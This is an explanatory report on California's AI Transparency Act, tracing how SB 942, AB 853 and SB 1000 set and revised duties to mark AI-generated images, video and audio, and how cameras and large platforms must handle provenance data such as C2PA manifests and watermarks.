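# California's AI Transparency Act: what SB 942, AB 853 and SB 1000 each changed, and why

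## What the Act regulates and when each part applies

The California AI Transparency Act (the Act) is meant to let people check where a picture, video or sound recording came from. It applies mainly to the makers of generative AI, software that produces new content resembling the material it learned from. They must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and give the public a free tool for reading the mark. The Act begins at section 22757 of California's Business and Professions Code.

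Three bills gave the Act its present form. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), or SB 942, by State Senator Josh Becker, placed the marking duty on the largest AI providers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), or AB 853, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, delayed the start and added duties for large online platforms, websites that offer AI models for download, and makers of cameras and phones. Becker's SB 1000 (enacted text in CalMatters, 2026) rewrote the providers' duties in September 2026, less than two months after they took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2713, a shorter bill by Wicks that revises what platforms must do, on the same day as SB 1000.

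*SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Senator Josh Becker's second bill, describes the state's approach as a three-step plan to label all AI content as fake, label a good part of real content as real, and show those labels prominently online. One fake the committee had in mind was a video call in Hong Kong on which everyone except the victim was fabricated, after which a multinational company lost $25.6 million. Another was a recording, spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. The Act requires disclosure but does not ban such fakes. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Becker's office, quotes him as wanting to give people better information and let them decide what to trust.

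### How a file can carry information about its origin

The Act uses the term "provenance data" for information about where content came from and how it has changed since. The simplest place to put it is the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the content. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example of a photograph, whose metadata might record the camera, the date and time, and the exact location. Plain metadata like this is weak evidence because anyone with ordinary editing software can change or delete it. It can also reveal too much about the photographer. The Act therefore has a separate category, "system provenance data", for information that can't reasonably be tied to a particular user and that concerns either the device, system or service used or the content's authenticity.

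A cryptographic signature makes tampering with metadata detectable. The signer's software reduces the metadata to a hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the metadata changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the metadata has not changed since signing and that the holder of the secret key signed it. A certificate, of the same general type that secures websites, links the public key to a named organisation.

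The best-known scheme of this kind for media is the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the coalition draws on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, a venture of the BBC and Microsoft. The standard's basic unit is the "manifest", a signed set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The manifest also contains a hash of the file's bytes, which the standard calls a hard binding. If someone moves the manifest from a genuine photograph to a fake, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. In October 2023, Leica became the first company to build the system into a consumer camera. Adobe's software and several image generators now attach manifests too.

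A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, but the statement itself may be false. A manifest that names a human author can pass every cryptographic check even if an AI model made the image. The manifest's reliability therefore depends largely on who signs it. The Act puts the duty to disclose on the company whose system made the file, which is at least in a position to know. A signature also cannot stop the manifest from being removed. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip it, and the file then looks like one that never had a manifest.

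A watermark sits in the content itself, so deleting the metadata leaves it in place. It can be visible, like a logo in the corner of a picture, or it can be a pattern of tiny adjustments to pixels or sound. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes invisible watermarks such as Google's SynthID as imperceptible to humans but detectable by a specific algorithm. Checking a watermark gives a less definite answer than checking a signature. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a signature either verifies or fails, whereas a watermark detector makes a statistical judgement that the pattern is too regular to be chance. An invisible watermark also usually has room for only a short code, far less than a manifest can hold.

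The two methods can work together. Under version 2.4 of the C2PA standard, an invisible watermark can serve as a "soft binding", according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). The watermark holds an identifier, and if the manifest is missing, software uses the identifier to look up a copy in an online repository. A fingerprint can do the same job without adding anything to the file, because software computes it from features of the content and matches it against near-duplicates. OpenAI, for example, already pairs C2PA manifests with SynthID watermarks, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026).

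The Act defines metadata and digital signatures in general terms, without naming a particular standard or product. The trade publication TechInformed pointed out in August 2026 that the statute does not mention C2PA. The Act refers to industry standards in general, so providers can choose a method, but there is some room for argument about which methods qualify.

### Latent and manifest disclosure

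The Act classifies marks by whether a person can perceive them. For example, the words "AI-generated" across the bottom corner of an AI-generated image of a flooded shopping street are a manifest disclosure. In AB 853, the California Legislature defined "manifest" as "easily perceived, understood, or recognized by a natural person".

If the same picture has no words on it, a viewer sees only a flooded street, but the file may still hold the provider's name, the name and version of the AI system, the date and time of creation and a unique identifier. This is a latent disclosure, and the Act defines "latent" as "present but not manifest". The provider may put these details in the file itself or include a mark that links to a permanent web page listing them. Either way, the viewer needs software to find them.

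The two kinds of mark fail in different circumstances. Cropping the bottom of the flooded street image removes the visible label but may well leave an invisible watermark intact. A website that discards metadata on upload destroys a signed record, though the label stays visible.

"Manifest" means different things in the Act and in C2PA. A C2PA manifest is a block of hidden data, so under the Act it is a latent disclosure. A "manifest disclosure" under the Act need not involve C2PA. Watermarks can be manifest or latent disclosures, depending on whether people can see or hear them.

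SB 942 made the latent disclosure compulsory and required providers to offer users the option of a manifest one. SB 1000 removed the requirement to offer a manifest disclosure. It also deleted the definitions of "latent" and "manifest", although the text still calls the compulsory mark a "latent disclosure".

### Images, video and audio, but not text

The Act defines a generative AI system as one that can produce synthetic content "including text, images, video, and audio", but the marking requirement and the free checking tool cover only "image, video, or audio content", or a combination of these. SB 1000 did not change that limit. If a chatbot writes an essay and illustrates it, its provider must mark the illustrations but not the essay. The maker of a system that produces only text can meet the definition of a regulated provider without producing anything it has to mark.

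The statute does not explain the gap. Technical limits may be part of the reason. In June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that standards for watermarking images and video had made some progress, but that it was far less clear how to watermark text.

### Enactment, operative dates and the urgency clause

California law distinguishes between a law's enactment, its effective date and its operative date, though people often describe all three as the law "taking effect". A bill is enacted once the governor has signed it and the Secretary of State has given it a chapter number. It becomes part of the statutes on its effective date, normally the following January 1. Its duties become binding on its operative date, which the legislature can set as it likes, as Capitol Weekly's *Effective versus operative dates of statutes* explains. SB 942 was enacted in September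 2024 and took effect on January 1, 2025, but its operative date was a year later to give companies time to prepare.

AB 853 postponed that date. Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, the day providers' duties would otherwise have begun. A bill normally has to be enacted at least 90 days before January 1 to take effect that day, and AB 853 was enacted only 80 days before. It qualified for an exception in the state constitution because the legislature passed it before the mid-session recess and it was still with the governor once the recess began.

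SB 1000 instead used an urgency clause, which makes a law effective on enactment. Each house must pass the clause and the bill in separate votes, each by two-thirds of its members, and the bill must state why it is necessary for the "immediate preservation of the public peace, health, or safety", according to Capitol Weekly's *Urgency clause bills in the California Legislature*. The reasons given in SB 1000 are misinformation about public health and elections, along with fraud and extortion.

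The committee's June analysis presented SB 1000 as an update to SB 942 before the Act began to apply on August 2. The legislature missed that date. On August 10, TechInformed reported, SB 1000 was still item 61 on the Assembly's list of bills awaiting a final vote. The original provider duties therefore applied for 59 days, until Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30. Without its urgency clause, they would have applied until January 1, 2027. AB 2713 did not need such a clause and had none, because the platform duties it revises start on that date anyway, as the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) confirms.

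| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2024 | Newsom signs SB 942 (chapter 291) | Creates the Act, to start on January 1, 2026 |
| October 13, 2025 | Newsom signs AB 853 (chapter 674) | Moves the start to August 2, 2026, and adds later duties for other businesses |
| August 2, 2026 | The Act becomes operative | AI providers' duties under SB 942 begin |
| September 30, 2026 | Newsom signs SB 1000 (chapter 861) and AB 2713 (chapter 856) | SB 1000 replaces the providers' duties at once; AB 2713 revises the platform duties before they start |
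| January 1, 2027 | Platform and hosting duties become operative | Large online platforms and sites that offer AI models for download must comply |
| January 1, 2028 | Capture device duties become operative | Applies to cameras, phones and recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California from this date |
| January 1, 2029 | The exemption for assistive technology ends | AI systems that mainly serve people with disabilities come under the Act |

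The 2028 rule covers phones and cameras that their manufacturers first produced for sale in California on or after January 1, 2028, even if they were made elsewhere, such as in a factory in Asia. Older devices are not covered. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026), a news report for the website SFist, wrongly described the rule as covering phones and cameras manufactured in California. Until the 2029 date, the Act does not apply at all to tools such as AI voices for people who have lost their speech.

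The Act took effect on Sunday, August 2, 2026, the same day the European Union's rules on marking AI content began to apply. Section 22757.6 of the code, as worded by AB 853, sets that date ("This chapter shall become operative on August 2, 2026"), and SB 1000 did not amend that section. Some sources instead give Saturday, August 1, including Maxwell and the headline of the announcement from Senator Josh Becker's office.

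## The 2024 approach: SB 942 puts the duty on the largest AI providers

Senator Becker argued for SB 942 on the grounds that the company whose system makes a picture should mark it, and that anyone who later sees the picture should be able to check it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, he said AI-generated content was becoming indistinguishable from genuine content. He wanted industry leaders to take responsibility for labelling it and to develop tools that could identify it, "especially when there is no visible disclosure". When critics pointed out that watermarks were easy to remove, he replied that they would not prevent every abuse but would still give "a measure of protection against harm".

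The AI company is a natural place to put this duty because it controls the file when it is created, so nobody has to guess later whether a picture looks artificial. TechNet, a technology trade association and one of the bill's main opponents, agreed in its June 11 letter, *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), that a provider can build provenance data or a watermark into content from its own AI tools.

Several large companies had already made a similar promise. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, they agreed to develop watermarks or provenance data for the audio and visual content their public systems produced, and tools to determine whether a particular item came from their own system. The mark would identify the service or model, but not necessarily the user. SB 942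 as enacted is close to a compulsory version of that promise, although the committee said the bill was modeled on the federal AI Labeling Act of 2023 by Senators Schatz and Kennedy. Unlike the companies' promise, SB 942 has no exception for content that people can readily tell from reality, so even a cartoon needs a hidden mark.

Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that wanted changes to the bill, supported the principle of disclosure. In comments quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the group argued that disclosure would bring some accuracy to difficult debates "without banning or removing content".

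### What the enacted text required

SB 942 applied to "covered providers", which then meant makers of generative AI systems that were publicly accessible in California and had over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the enacted text of SB 942, required each of them to offer a free, public "AI detection tool" that let people assess whether the provider's own system had created or altered an image, video or audio file. Users could upload the file or link to it. The tool also needed a programming interface so that other software, such as a newsroom's verification system, could send it files without anyone visiting the provider's website.

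The tool had to show any system provenance data it found in the file but withhold "personal provenance data", meaning personal information or unique details of a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. A person checking a picture might learn which AI model made it and when, but not whose account it came from. If the provider's records connect the unique identifier in the hidden mark to an account, the identifier arguably counts as personal provenance data, and the tool would then have to hide one of the details that the mark was supposed to carry.

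SB 942 also protected the privacy of people who used the detection tool. The provider could not collect or keep their personal information, except contact details from people who sent feedback and agreed to be contacted. It also could not keep submitted files for longer than it needed to comply with the law. The provider had to collect feedback on how well the tool worked and consider relevant comments when trying to improve it. The law set no minimum accuracy for the tool.

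The latent disclosure was compulsory. Providers could embed its four details (provider, system and version, time, and identifier) or link to them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill allowed links because a small or low-resolution picture might not have room for all four details. A short link could repeat many times across the picture, so that a copy would remain after cropping. The provider's own tool had to be able to detect the disclosure, which also had to be consistent with "widely accepted industry standards". The committee noted that the bill carefully avoided the word "watermark", which left providers free to use another method.

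Users could choose whether to include the manifest disclosure. If they did, the label had to identify the content as AI-generated and be clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium and understandable to a reasonable person. The Assembly committee considered the latent disclosure "more important by far".

SB 942 was less clear about real content that someone had edited with AI. The detection tool and the optional visible label covered content that the provider's system had "created or altered", but the hidden, or latent, disclosure was compulsory only in content "created by" the system. If a user asked an AI editor to remove one person from a genuine photograph, the provider had to offer a visible label and its tool had to let people check for the alteration, but it was unclear whether the provider also had to add the latent disclosure that the tool would look for. The details required in that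 disclosure suggest that the provider did, since they include the time of the content's "creation or alteration".

Some of these duties were absolute, while others applied only as far as they were feasible or reasonable:

| Duty under SB 942 | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Make a free detection tool available | None |
| Keep the tool open to the public | The provider may set "reasonable limitations" to deal with demonstrable risks to its AI system's security or integrity |
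| Accept uploads and links, and offer a programming interface | None |
| Show system provenance data and withhold personal provenance data | None |
| Offer users a clear visible label | None |
| Put a latent disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio | None |
| Include the four details in the latent disclosure | To the extent "technically feasible and reasonable" |
| Make the latent disclosure detectable by the provider's tool | None |
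| Follow widely accepted industry standards for the latent disclosure | None |
| Make both kinds of disclosure permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove | To the extent "technically feasible" |

A provider had to include the hidden mark and offer the tool, even if it argued that doing so was too difficult. It could leave out a detail, such as the version number, if including it was not feasible or not reasonable. The durability rule, at least as worded, was stricter. It made an exception for what was not technically feasible but not for what was unreasonable, so a provider could not reject a tougher watermark just because it was too expensive.

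### How the bill lost text and the compulsory label

When Becker introduced the bill on January 17, 2024, it was a single sentence stating the legislature's intent to create a way for consumers to determine easily whether AI had made "images, audio, video, or text". The first full version followed on March 20, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). It required providers to offer a detection tool that covered text as well as images, video and audio. It also required a visible label on images, text and video, whether or not the user wanted one, and a hidden mark in images, audio and video. The state's Department of Technology would run a public registry of providers with links to their detection tools.

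TechNet led the opposition, together with NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. In TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), an appeal for No votes, the coalition wrote that "there isn't a program that can watermark text" and asked legislators to remove the references to it. This somewhat overstated what the bill demanded, because text was not on the list of content that needed a hidden mark. But the detection tool still had to recognise a provider's text, which was a real practical problem. Without a hidden mark, the tool would have had to rely on something like a record of past outputs or a guess from the writing style.

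In April, Oakland Privacy opposed the detection tool and the registry, though it supported disclosure in general. It objected to tools that guess whether AI wrote a text, and reported that one of the largest had classed sections of the United States Constitution as highly likely to be AI-generated. It also expected these tools to wrongly flag the writing of many people who use English as a second language.

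The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dealt with both complaints at its hearing on June 18. Its amendments removed text from the lists of covered content on the grounds that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale", a reason the statute itself does not give. The bill now covered images, video, audio and "other digital content", and the committee warned that someone could read that last phrase to include text. The phrase stayed until August 19, when a further amendment limited the duties to images, video, audio and combinations of them.

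The committee kept the detection tool. It replied to Oakland Privacy that SB 942 only required each provider to recognise its own output, not all AI content, and that the provider would know exactly what mark to look for. A provider whose system ran entirely online could also keep a record of everything the system made, perhaps as cryptographic hashes. The argument about known marks is convincing for images and sound, at least while the mark is intact. The suggestion about hashes is weaker, because resizing or recompressing a picture changes its hash.

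The June amendments also made the visible label optional. The day after the hearing, *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, still described the bill as requiring providers to label content with both visible and imperceptible disclosures.

At the same time, the committee tightened the requirements for the hidden mark. It listed the details the mark had to convey, including which parts of the content AI had created or altered, and required the tool to let users identify those parts. The legislature dropped both requirements to identify the AI-made parts on August 19, so the tool could return the same result for a wholly artificial picture and a genuine photograph with one small AI edit.

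The coalition's other main argument was that the technology was too immature to mandate. TechNet cited University of Maryland researchers who had broken all the watermarking methods then available and had also inserted fake watermarks, which produced false positives. The Assembly committee agreed that watermarking was "in its infancy" and described a simple forgery in which someone runs a real photograph through an AI system that adds only a watermark, making the photograph appear artificial. The coalition therefore wanted California to wait for the federal Department of Commerce, which President Biden had told to identify standards for labelling and authenticating content. In the meantime, the coalition preferred simpler consumer disclosures.

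California did not wait, but the coalition won some concessions. By August, the group was opposing the bill "unless amended" and had proposed a technical feasibility standard. The bill had applied such a standard to the durability of the marks since March. On August 19, the legislature extended it to the details in the latent disclosure and gave companies until January 2026 to prepare. Four days later, the legislature added "and reasonable" and allowed providers to limit access to the tool for security reasons. It also deleted "create" from the duty to "create and make available" a tool, so a provider could offer one built by someone else. It is not clear who asked for each change, though extending the feasibility standard closely matches what the coalition had requested.

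Some of TechNet's objections did not match the bill's text. Its June letter still listed the state registry among the bill's requirements, almost four weeks after the Senate had removed it. TechNet also argued that platforms could not reliably detect content from other companies' AI tools, but no version of SB 942 placed duties on platforms. That objection applied much better to AB 3211, a broader bill by Wicks in the same year.

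After some of the amendments, the Techdirt blog post *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder* still argued that the bill was fundamentally flawed because it made "nascent AI companies" create detection tools. The enacted version eases that burden by exempting smaller systems and letting providers use someone else's tool. But a start-up with few staff can still pass a million monthly users quickly if its product becomes popular.

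The bill had few organised supporters, but legislators passed it by wide margins. The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no letters in favour by its April hearing. By June the supporters were Transparency Coalition.ai and PERK Advocacy, a children's education rights group. Oakland Privacy joined them later. According to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), the bill passed its first committee by 10 votes to 1 and the Senate by 32 to 1 on May 21. The Assembly passed it by 73 to 0 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 35 to 2 the next day.

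The opposition may have faded by then. The Senate's final analysis, with positions checked on August 28, listed no opponents, but the Assembly's analysis of the same version still quoted TechNet's objections.

### Checking one image

Suppose a user made the earlier AI-generated picture of a flooded shopping street with a large provider's image generator in August 2026, while SB 942's original duties applied. The provider offers to add a visible label, but the user declines because he wants people to mistake the picture for a news photograph. The system adds a hidden mark anyway, and he posts the picture on social media.

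A woman who owns a shop on the street sees the post and doubts it. She saves the picture and uploads it to the provider's detection tool. If the mark is intact, the tool detects it and shows that the provider's system made the picture. The result probably also includes the system's name and version and the time of creation, but it does not identify the person who used the system. The provider has to delete her copy once it no longer needs it for the check.

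This only works if she picks the right tool, because the law requires each one to recognise only its own provider's output. If the tool finds nothing, the photograph may be real, another company's system may have made it, or the mark may have been lost when someone copied or edited the file. She could try other providers' tools one by one, but she would first have to find them. The registry that the Senate removed in May 2024 would have given her a list with links, but it would not have included systems below the user threshold.

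A shared format would have reduced this problem, because one program can read the manifests of every provider that uses the C2PA standard. SB 942 allowed a shared format but did not require one. It referred to widely accepted industry standards, but required only the provider's own tool to be able to detect the provider's mark. The European Union's AI Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April 2024, called for marking techniques that were "interoperable" as far as technically feasible.

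She also had to be suspicious in the first place. Nobody had to show the hidden data to people who saw the picture online, so someone scrolling past the flooded street would see no warning. SB 942 was the first step of the three-step plan, and the legislature left the other two to later bills. Without labels on real content, someone could dismiss a genuine photograph of a flood as AI-generated. The Senate Judiciary Committee called this problem the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron.

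Techdirt argued that the remedy legislators chose did not fit the abuses they cited, and some of the committees' own examples support this. In January 2024, between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Most would have had no file to upload to a detection tool during the call. Such a tool also does little for the victim of deepfake pornography, who already knows the images are fake and is harmed anyway. SB 942 is better suited to cases like the flooded street, where a journalist has the file and can check it before publishing.

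## The 2025 approach: AB 853 adds platforms, model hosts and cameras

SB 942 did not require websites to show users the hidden marks it mandated, or cameras to mark genuine photographs. Assemblymember Wicks had tried to require both in 2024 with AB 3211, which covered AI developers, online platforms and makers of recording equipment. The Assembly passed it unanimously, but it died on the Senate floor. In 2025 she introduced AB 853, which delayed the providers' duties in SB 942 but otherwise left them unchanged, and added duties for businesses that record, host or spread content.

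### AB 3211 and its critics

AB 3211 was more demanding than either SB 942 or AB 853. According to an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), AI developers would have had to embed provenance data in their output, publish detection tools and test how easily an attacker could forge the data. Platforms with at least two million monthly users in California would have had to preserve and visibly label AI content, even when the provenance data was missing or unreadable. Makers of recording devices would have had to offer marking as an option and issue firmware updates that could have added it to cameras people already owned. The state's Department of Technology would have enforced the bill, with penalties of up to $100,000 for an intentional violation.

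In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, Dean W. Ball, then an AI policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, criticised the version that the Assembly had passed. He objected that it had no size threshold for AI developers, so a graduate student with a small model for predicting DNA sequences would have had the same duties as a trillion-dollar company. The draft also required "maximally indelible" watermarks, meaning ones as hard to remove as the state of the art allowed. Ball pointed out that this standard would change whenever someone invented a better method, and that the draft did not say how quickly the industry had to adopt it.

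His other main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The draft required developers to keep a searchable database with a digital fingerprint of every "potentially deceptive" item their systems produced. Developers of open-weight models can't do this because they never see what other people make with the models on their own computers. The draft also barred websites from offering downloads of any AI system that did not add the required watermarks. Ball thought this could force Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, to take down most of its generative ones.

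Ball also argued that the bill would create false security, because someone could remove the watermark from a fake and upload it, and the platform would then label it authentic. But the draft, as Ball noted, had a separate label for content with no watermark. A stripped fake should have received that label, although some viewers might still have found it reassuring.

AB 853 left out the fingerprint database, the "maximally indelible" standard, and a rule that would have required chatbots to get the user's consent at the start of every conversation. But it eventually included a rule for websites that host AI models.

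### The case for showing marks and marking real recordings

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) sponsored AB 853. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes and campaigns for it. In a letter quoted by CalMatters, CITED called SB 942 "an important foundation" but argued that the law also had to act when someone records a real event and when a platform spreads the result. Cameras would mark authentic recordings so that people could tell them from AI content, and platforms would show where a post came from so that people could judge it for themselves.

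Under SB 942, a viewer had to become suspicious, find the right company's detection tool and upload the file. People fooled by a good fake are the least likely to do this. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* (2025) gives the example of scam videos in which celebrities or politicians seem to recommend products and investments. It also cites research suggesting that consumers struggle to recognise deepfake videos and overestimate their ability to do so. A notice next to the video could reach people who would not think to check.

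Another example was the AI-generated videos of the June 2025 protests in Los Angeles. A July analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a news report on these videos, including one of a protester who preached peace and then threw a Molotov cocktail. People saw the videos in their feeds, where AB 853 would put provenance information. The news report also said that AI misinformation tends to reinforce what people already believe and rarely changes their minds. If so, a notice that a video is AI-generated may not change many minds either.

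The Assembly's analysts also thought cameras would be easier to regulate than AI, because only a limited number of companies make recording devices, whereas open-source code lets almost anyone run an image generator. They added that devices produce much less content than AI systems do, but they gave no figures, and this isn't obviously true when billions of people carry a phone camera. Their point about the number of manufacturers holds even if the claim about volume is wrong.

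Under AB 853, platforms only have to report the provenance data they can find. A picture may lack this data because it came from an old camera or an AI system that doesn't add it, or because someone removed it. Consumer Reports somewhat overstated what the bill achieved when its policy analyst Grace Gedye said the law would make platforms tell users whether content is "AI-generated, altered, or authentic".

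### What AB 853 required

AB 853's platform duties apply to large online platforms, defined as public social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines that had more than 2,000,000 unique monthly users in the preceding 12 months. A messaging service counts as "mass" if users can send content to more than 100 people at once, so an app with large group chats may qualify even if most of its messages are private. Broadband and telecommunications services are exempt.

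In the form that Newsom signed in 2025, the California Legislature required each large platform to do four things:

1. Detect whether content has provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body".
2. Show users clearly whether provenance data is available, which AI system or capture device created or substantially altered the content, and whether there is a digital signature.
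3. Let users inspect the system provenance data, either on the platform, through a link, or by downloading the content with the data attached.
4. Refrain from knowingly stripping system provenance data or digital signatures that meet those specifications, to the extent technically feasible.

The word "knowingly" protects a platform that loses data by accident. It probably does not protect one that keeps using compression software it knows deletes every C2PA manifest, unless the platform has no feasible way to keep the data.

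Because AB 853 covered only recognised specifications, platforms did not have to look for a private watermark that no standards body had adopted. SB 942 allowed providers to use such a watermark, since it required only that the provider's own tool be able to read the mark. A picture could therefore comply with SB 942 and still appear in a feed without any notice.

A GenAI hosting platform is a website or application that offers an AI system's source code or model weights for download. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) From January 1, 2027, a host may not knowingly offer a system that does not place the disclosures described in section 22757.3, which contains the providers' marking duty. The definition of a host includes the garbled phrase "model weights a generative artificial intelligence system by a resident of the state" because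 the drafters deleted "available for use" from an earlier version and left the rest.

It was also unclear which models the hosting rule covered. When AB 853 passed, section 22757.3 applied only to providers whose systems had over a million monthly users. A host could argue that a small research group's model didn't have to place disclosures, so hosting it was allowed. But the literal wording covers any system that does not place them, whoever made it. Consumer Reports described the rule as covering disclosures "required under SB 942", which fits the narrower reading.

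Makers of capture devices must give users the option to include a latent disclosure in their recordings, and the devices must embed it by default. The disclosure must convey the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. These requirements cover makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders, but not companies that only assemble devices.

AB 853 also narrowed the definition of personal provenance data, which detection tools must withhold. The term no longer covers anything inside a digital signature. If a photojournalist signs her pictures under her own name, for example, a tool can show that name to people who check the pictures.

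### One photograph from camera to feed

Suppose that in March 2028 the shop owner from the earlier example photographs her street again, and this time the flood is real. Her phone, a model first produced for sale that year, adds a hidden record to the photo with the phone's manufacturer, model and version, and the date and time. If the phone uses the C2PA standard, it also signs the record and ties it to the image with a hash. The law does not require the record to include her name or location.

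She posts the photograph on a large social network. The network detects the record, and its interface shows viewers that provenance data is available, which phone took the picture and that there is a signature. A neighbour who suspects the picture is AI-generated can open the record and read the rest. The network probably shrinks the picture to save space, but it is not allowed to knowingly discard the record if it can feasibly keep it.

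This gives her an answer to anyone who dismisses the photograph as AI-generated. It doesn't prove that the street flooded, because a phone would add much the same record to a photograph of an AI-generated picture on a screen. It also doesn't count against a neighbour whose photograph of the flood has no record, because he may have an older phone or may have turned the feature off.

### How the bill narrowed before it passed

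AB 853 began in February 2025 as a placeholder that changed one word of SB 942. Amendments on March 28 replaced this with duties for platforms and device makers, and amendments on May 23 added web browsers, model hosts and a ban on tools for removing marks. The Assembly passed that version 58 to 2 on June 2.

The biggest cuts to the bill came on September 5. The Legislature's September 8 floor analysis described the amendments as delaying the existing law, clarifying the bill and narrowing its scope. The Senate passed the new version 30 to 6 on September 11, and the Assembly accepted it 60 to 4 the next day.

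| Subject | Version of May 23, 2025 | Version of September 5, 2025, later enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Social media, content-sharing and messaging platforms, advertising networks, stand-alone search engines and web browsers | Social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines |
| Data that platforms must disclose | Any machine-readable provenance data they detect | Data that meets a standards body's widely adopted specifications |
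| Stripping of data by platforms | Banned | Banned if the platform does it knowingly and could feasibly avoid it |
| Personal provenance data | Platforms may not retain it | No rule |
| Hosts | Any website that makes an AI system available for use | Websites and applications that offer source code or model weights for download |
| Rule for hosts | Offer only systems whose marks are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove | Do not knowingly offer systems that fail to place the Act's disclosures |
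| Tools designed mainly to remove latent disclosures | Banned | No rule |
| Capture devices | Offer a mark and embed it by default, plus the further duties described below | Offer a mark and embed it by default |
| Start of the new duties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 for platforms and hosts, and January 1, 2028 for devices |

The May version contained several other duties for device makers, and the September amendments dropped them all. A phone manufacturer would have had to notify users about the provenance settings the first time they recorded something, show an indicator whenever the phone was adding data, and include an opt-out in the standard camera app. It would also have had to offer the marking option in other companies' camera apps and give those apps access to the phone's secure hardware. The enacted text still makes the mark an option, which implies users can turn it off,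 but the manufacturer doesn't have to tell them it exists.

Dropping web browsers made the Act more dependent on large platforms. A browser could have displayed provenance data on any website, including those with too few users to count as large platforms.

The ban on removal tools would have covered only software designed primarily to remove the marks, so it would not have applied to ordinary photo editors or screenshot functions. Without the ban, AB 853 restricts what platforms may do to the marks but does not stop companies from selling software that removes them.

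The May version required the label to name the AI system that made or altered a file, but not a camera. The September version, which was enacted, went further in this respect and requires platforms to name either. CITED's argument depended on this requirement, because marks on real recordings are of little use if viewers never see them.

### The objection that the law came too early

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade group for electronics companies, argued that AB 853's "essential flaw" was that it regulated before the tools for compliance were "widely available, widely adopted, or even fully developed". CTA had published its own standard for labelling AI-generated media, ANSI/CTA-2125, but said that companies need time to agree on any standard and put it into practice.

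TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wrote in spring 2025 that only a handful of devices on the market could add provenance data by default, and that they were not sure any video camera could. They suggested requiring each manufacturer to offer at least one product with the feature, phasing in the requirements, and exempting equipment sold to businesses. They also warned that platforms can lose provenance data unintentionally, for example through compression. The March version said that platforms "shall retain" the data, and the opponents proposed banning intentional removal instead. They thought it premature to add to SB 942 before it had taken effect.

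Wicks responded mainly with delays and exceptions. By the July hearing, she had agreed to give device makers two more years, because the technology for marking some kinds of recording was still developing. The September amendments gave platforms and hosts until 2027 and moved the providers' start date to August 2, 2026, to match the European Union's. They also brought the rule on stripping close to what the opponents had proposed.

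Device makers have to comply with their section "only to the extent technically feasible" and consistent with a standards body's widely adopted specifications. This exception covers the whole duty, including whether the device adds a mark at all, whereas SB 942 required providers to add a hidden mark even if they thought it was too difficult. If no widely adopted specification for voice recorders exists in 2028, their manufacturers may not have to do anything.

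The wording on dates may also give manufacturers more time. The duty applies to a device "first produced for sale in the state" from 2028 on. If "device" means a model rather than an individual unit, a phone model launched in late 2027 could stay in production for years without the feature.

CTA's objection was therefore much stronger against the May version than against the law that passed. The Senate's September analysis repeated CTA's passage from the July analysis word for word, although the amendments had by then dealt with much of it. TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association updated their argument to acknowledge the new references to feasibility and standards, but still called the device requirements "commercially impractical", especially for equipment sold to businesses. They also said that the September amendments imposed new obligations on platforms and hosts.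 This was partly wrong, since the bill had covered both since May and the amendments mostly reduced their obligations.

The two associations were right about some gaps in AB 853. The bill does not specify whether a platform is responsible for a video that it displays but another website hosts, or who is liable if someone alters content after the provider or camera has marked it.

They were also right that the legislature was building on an untested law. Providers will have had to mark content for only five months when the platform duties start. But waiting also has a drawback, because camera makers gain little from marking photographs if no platform displays the marks, and platforms have little reason to display marks that few cameras add. Consumer Reports expected AB 853 to speed up the adoption of voluntary standards such as C2PA, which is plausible because the law requires both camera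 makers and platforms to act.

### How AB 2713 rewrote the platform duties

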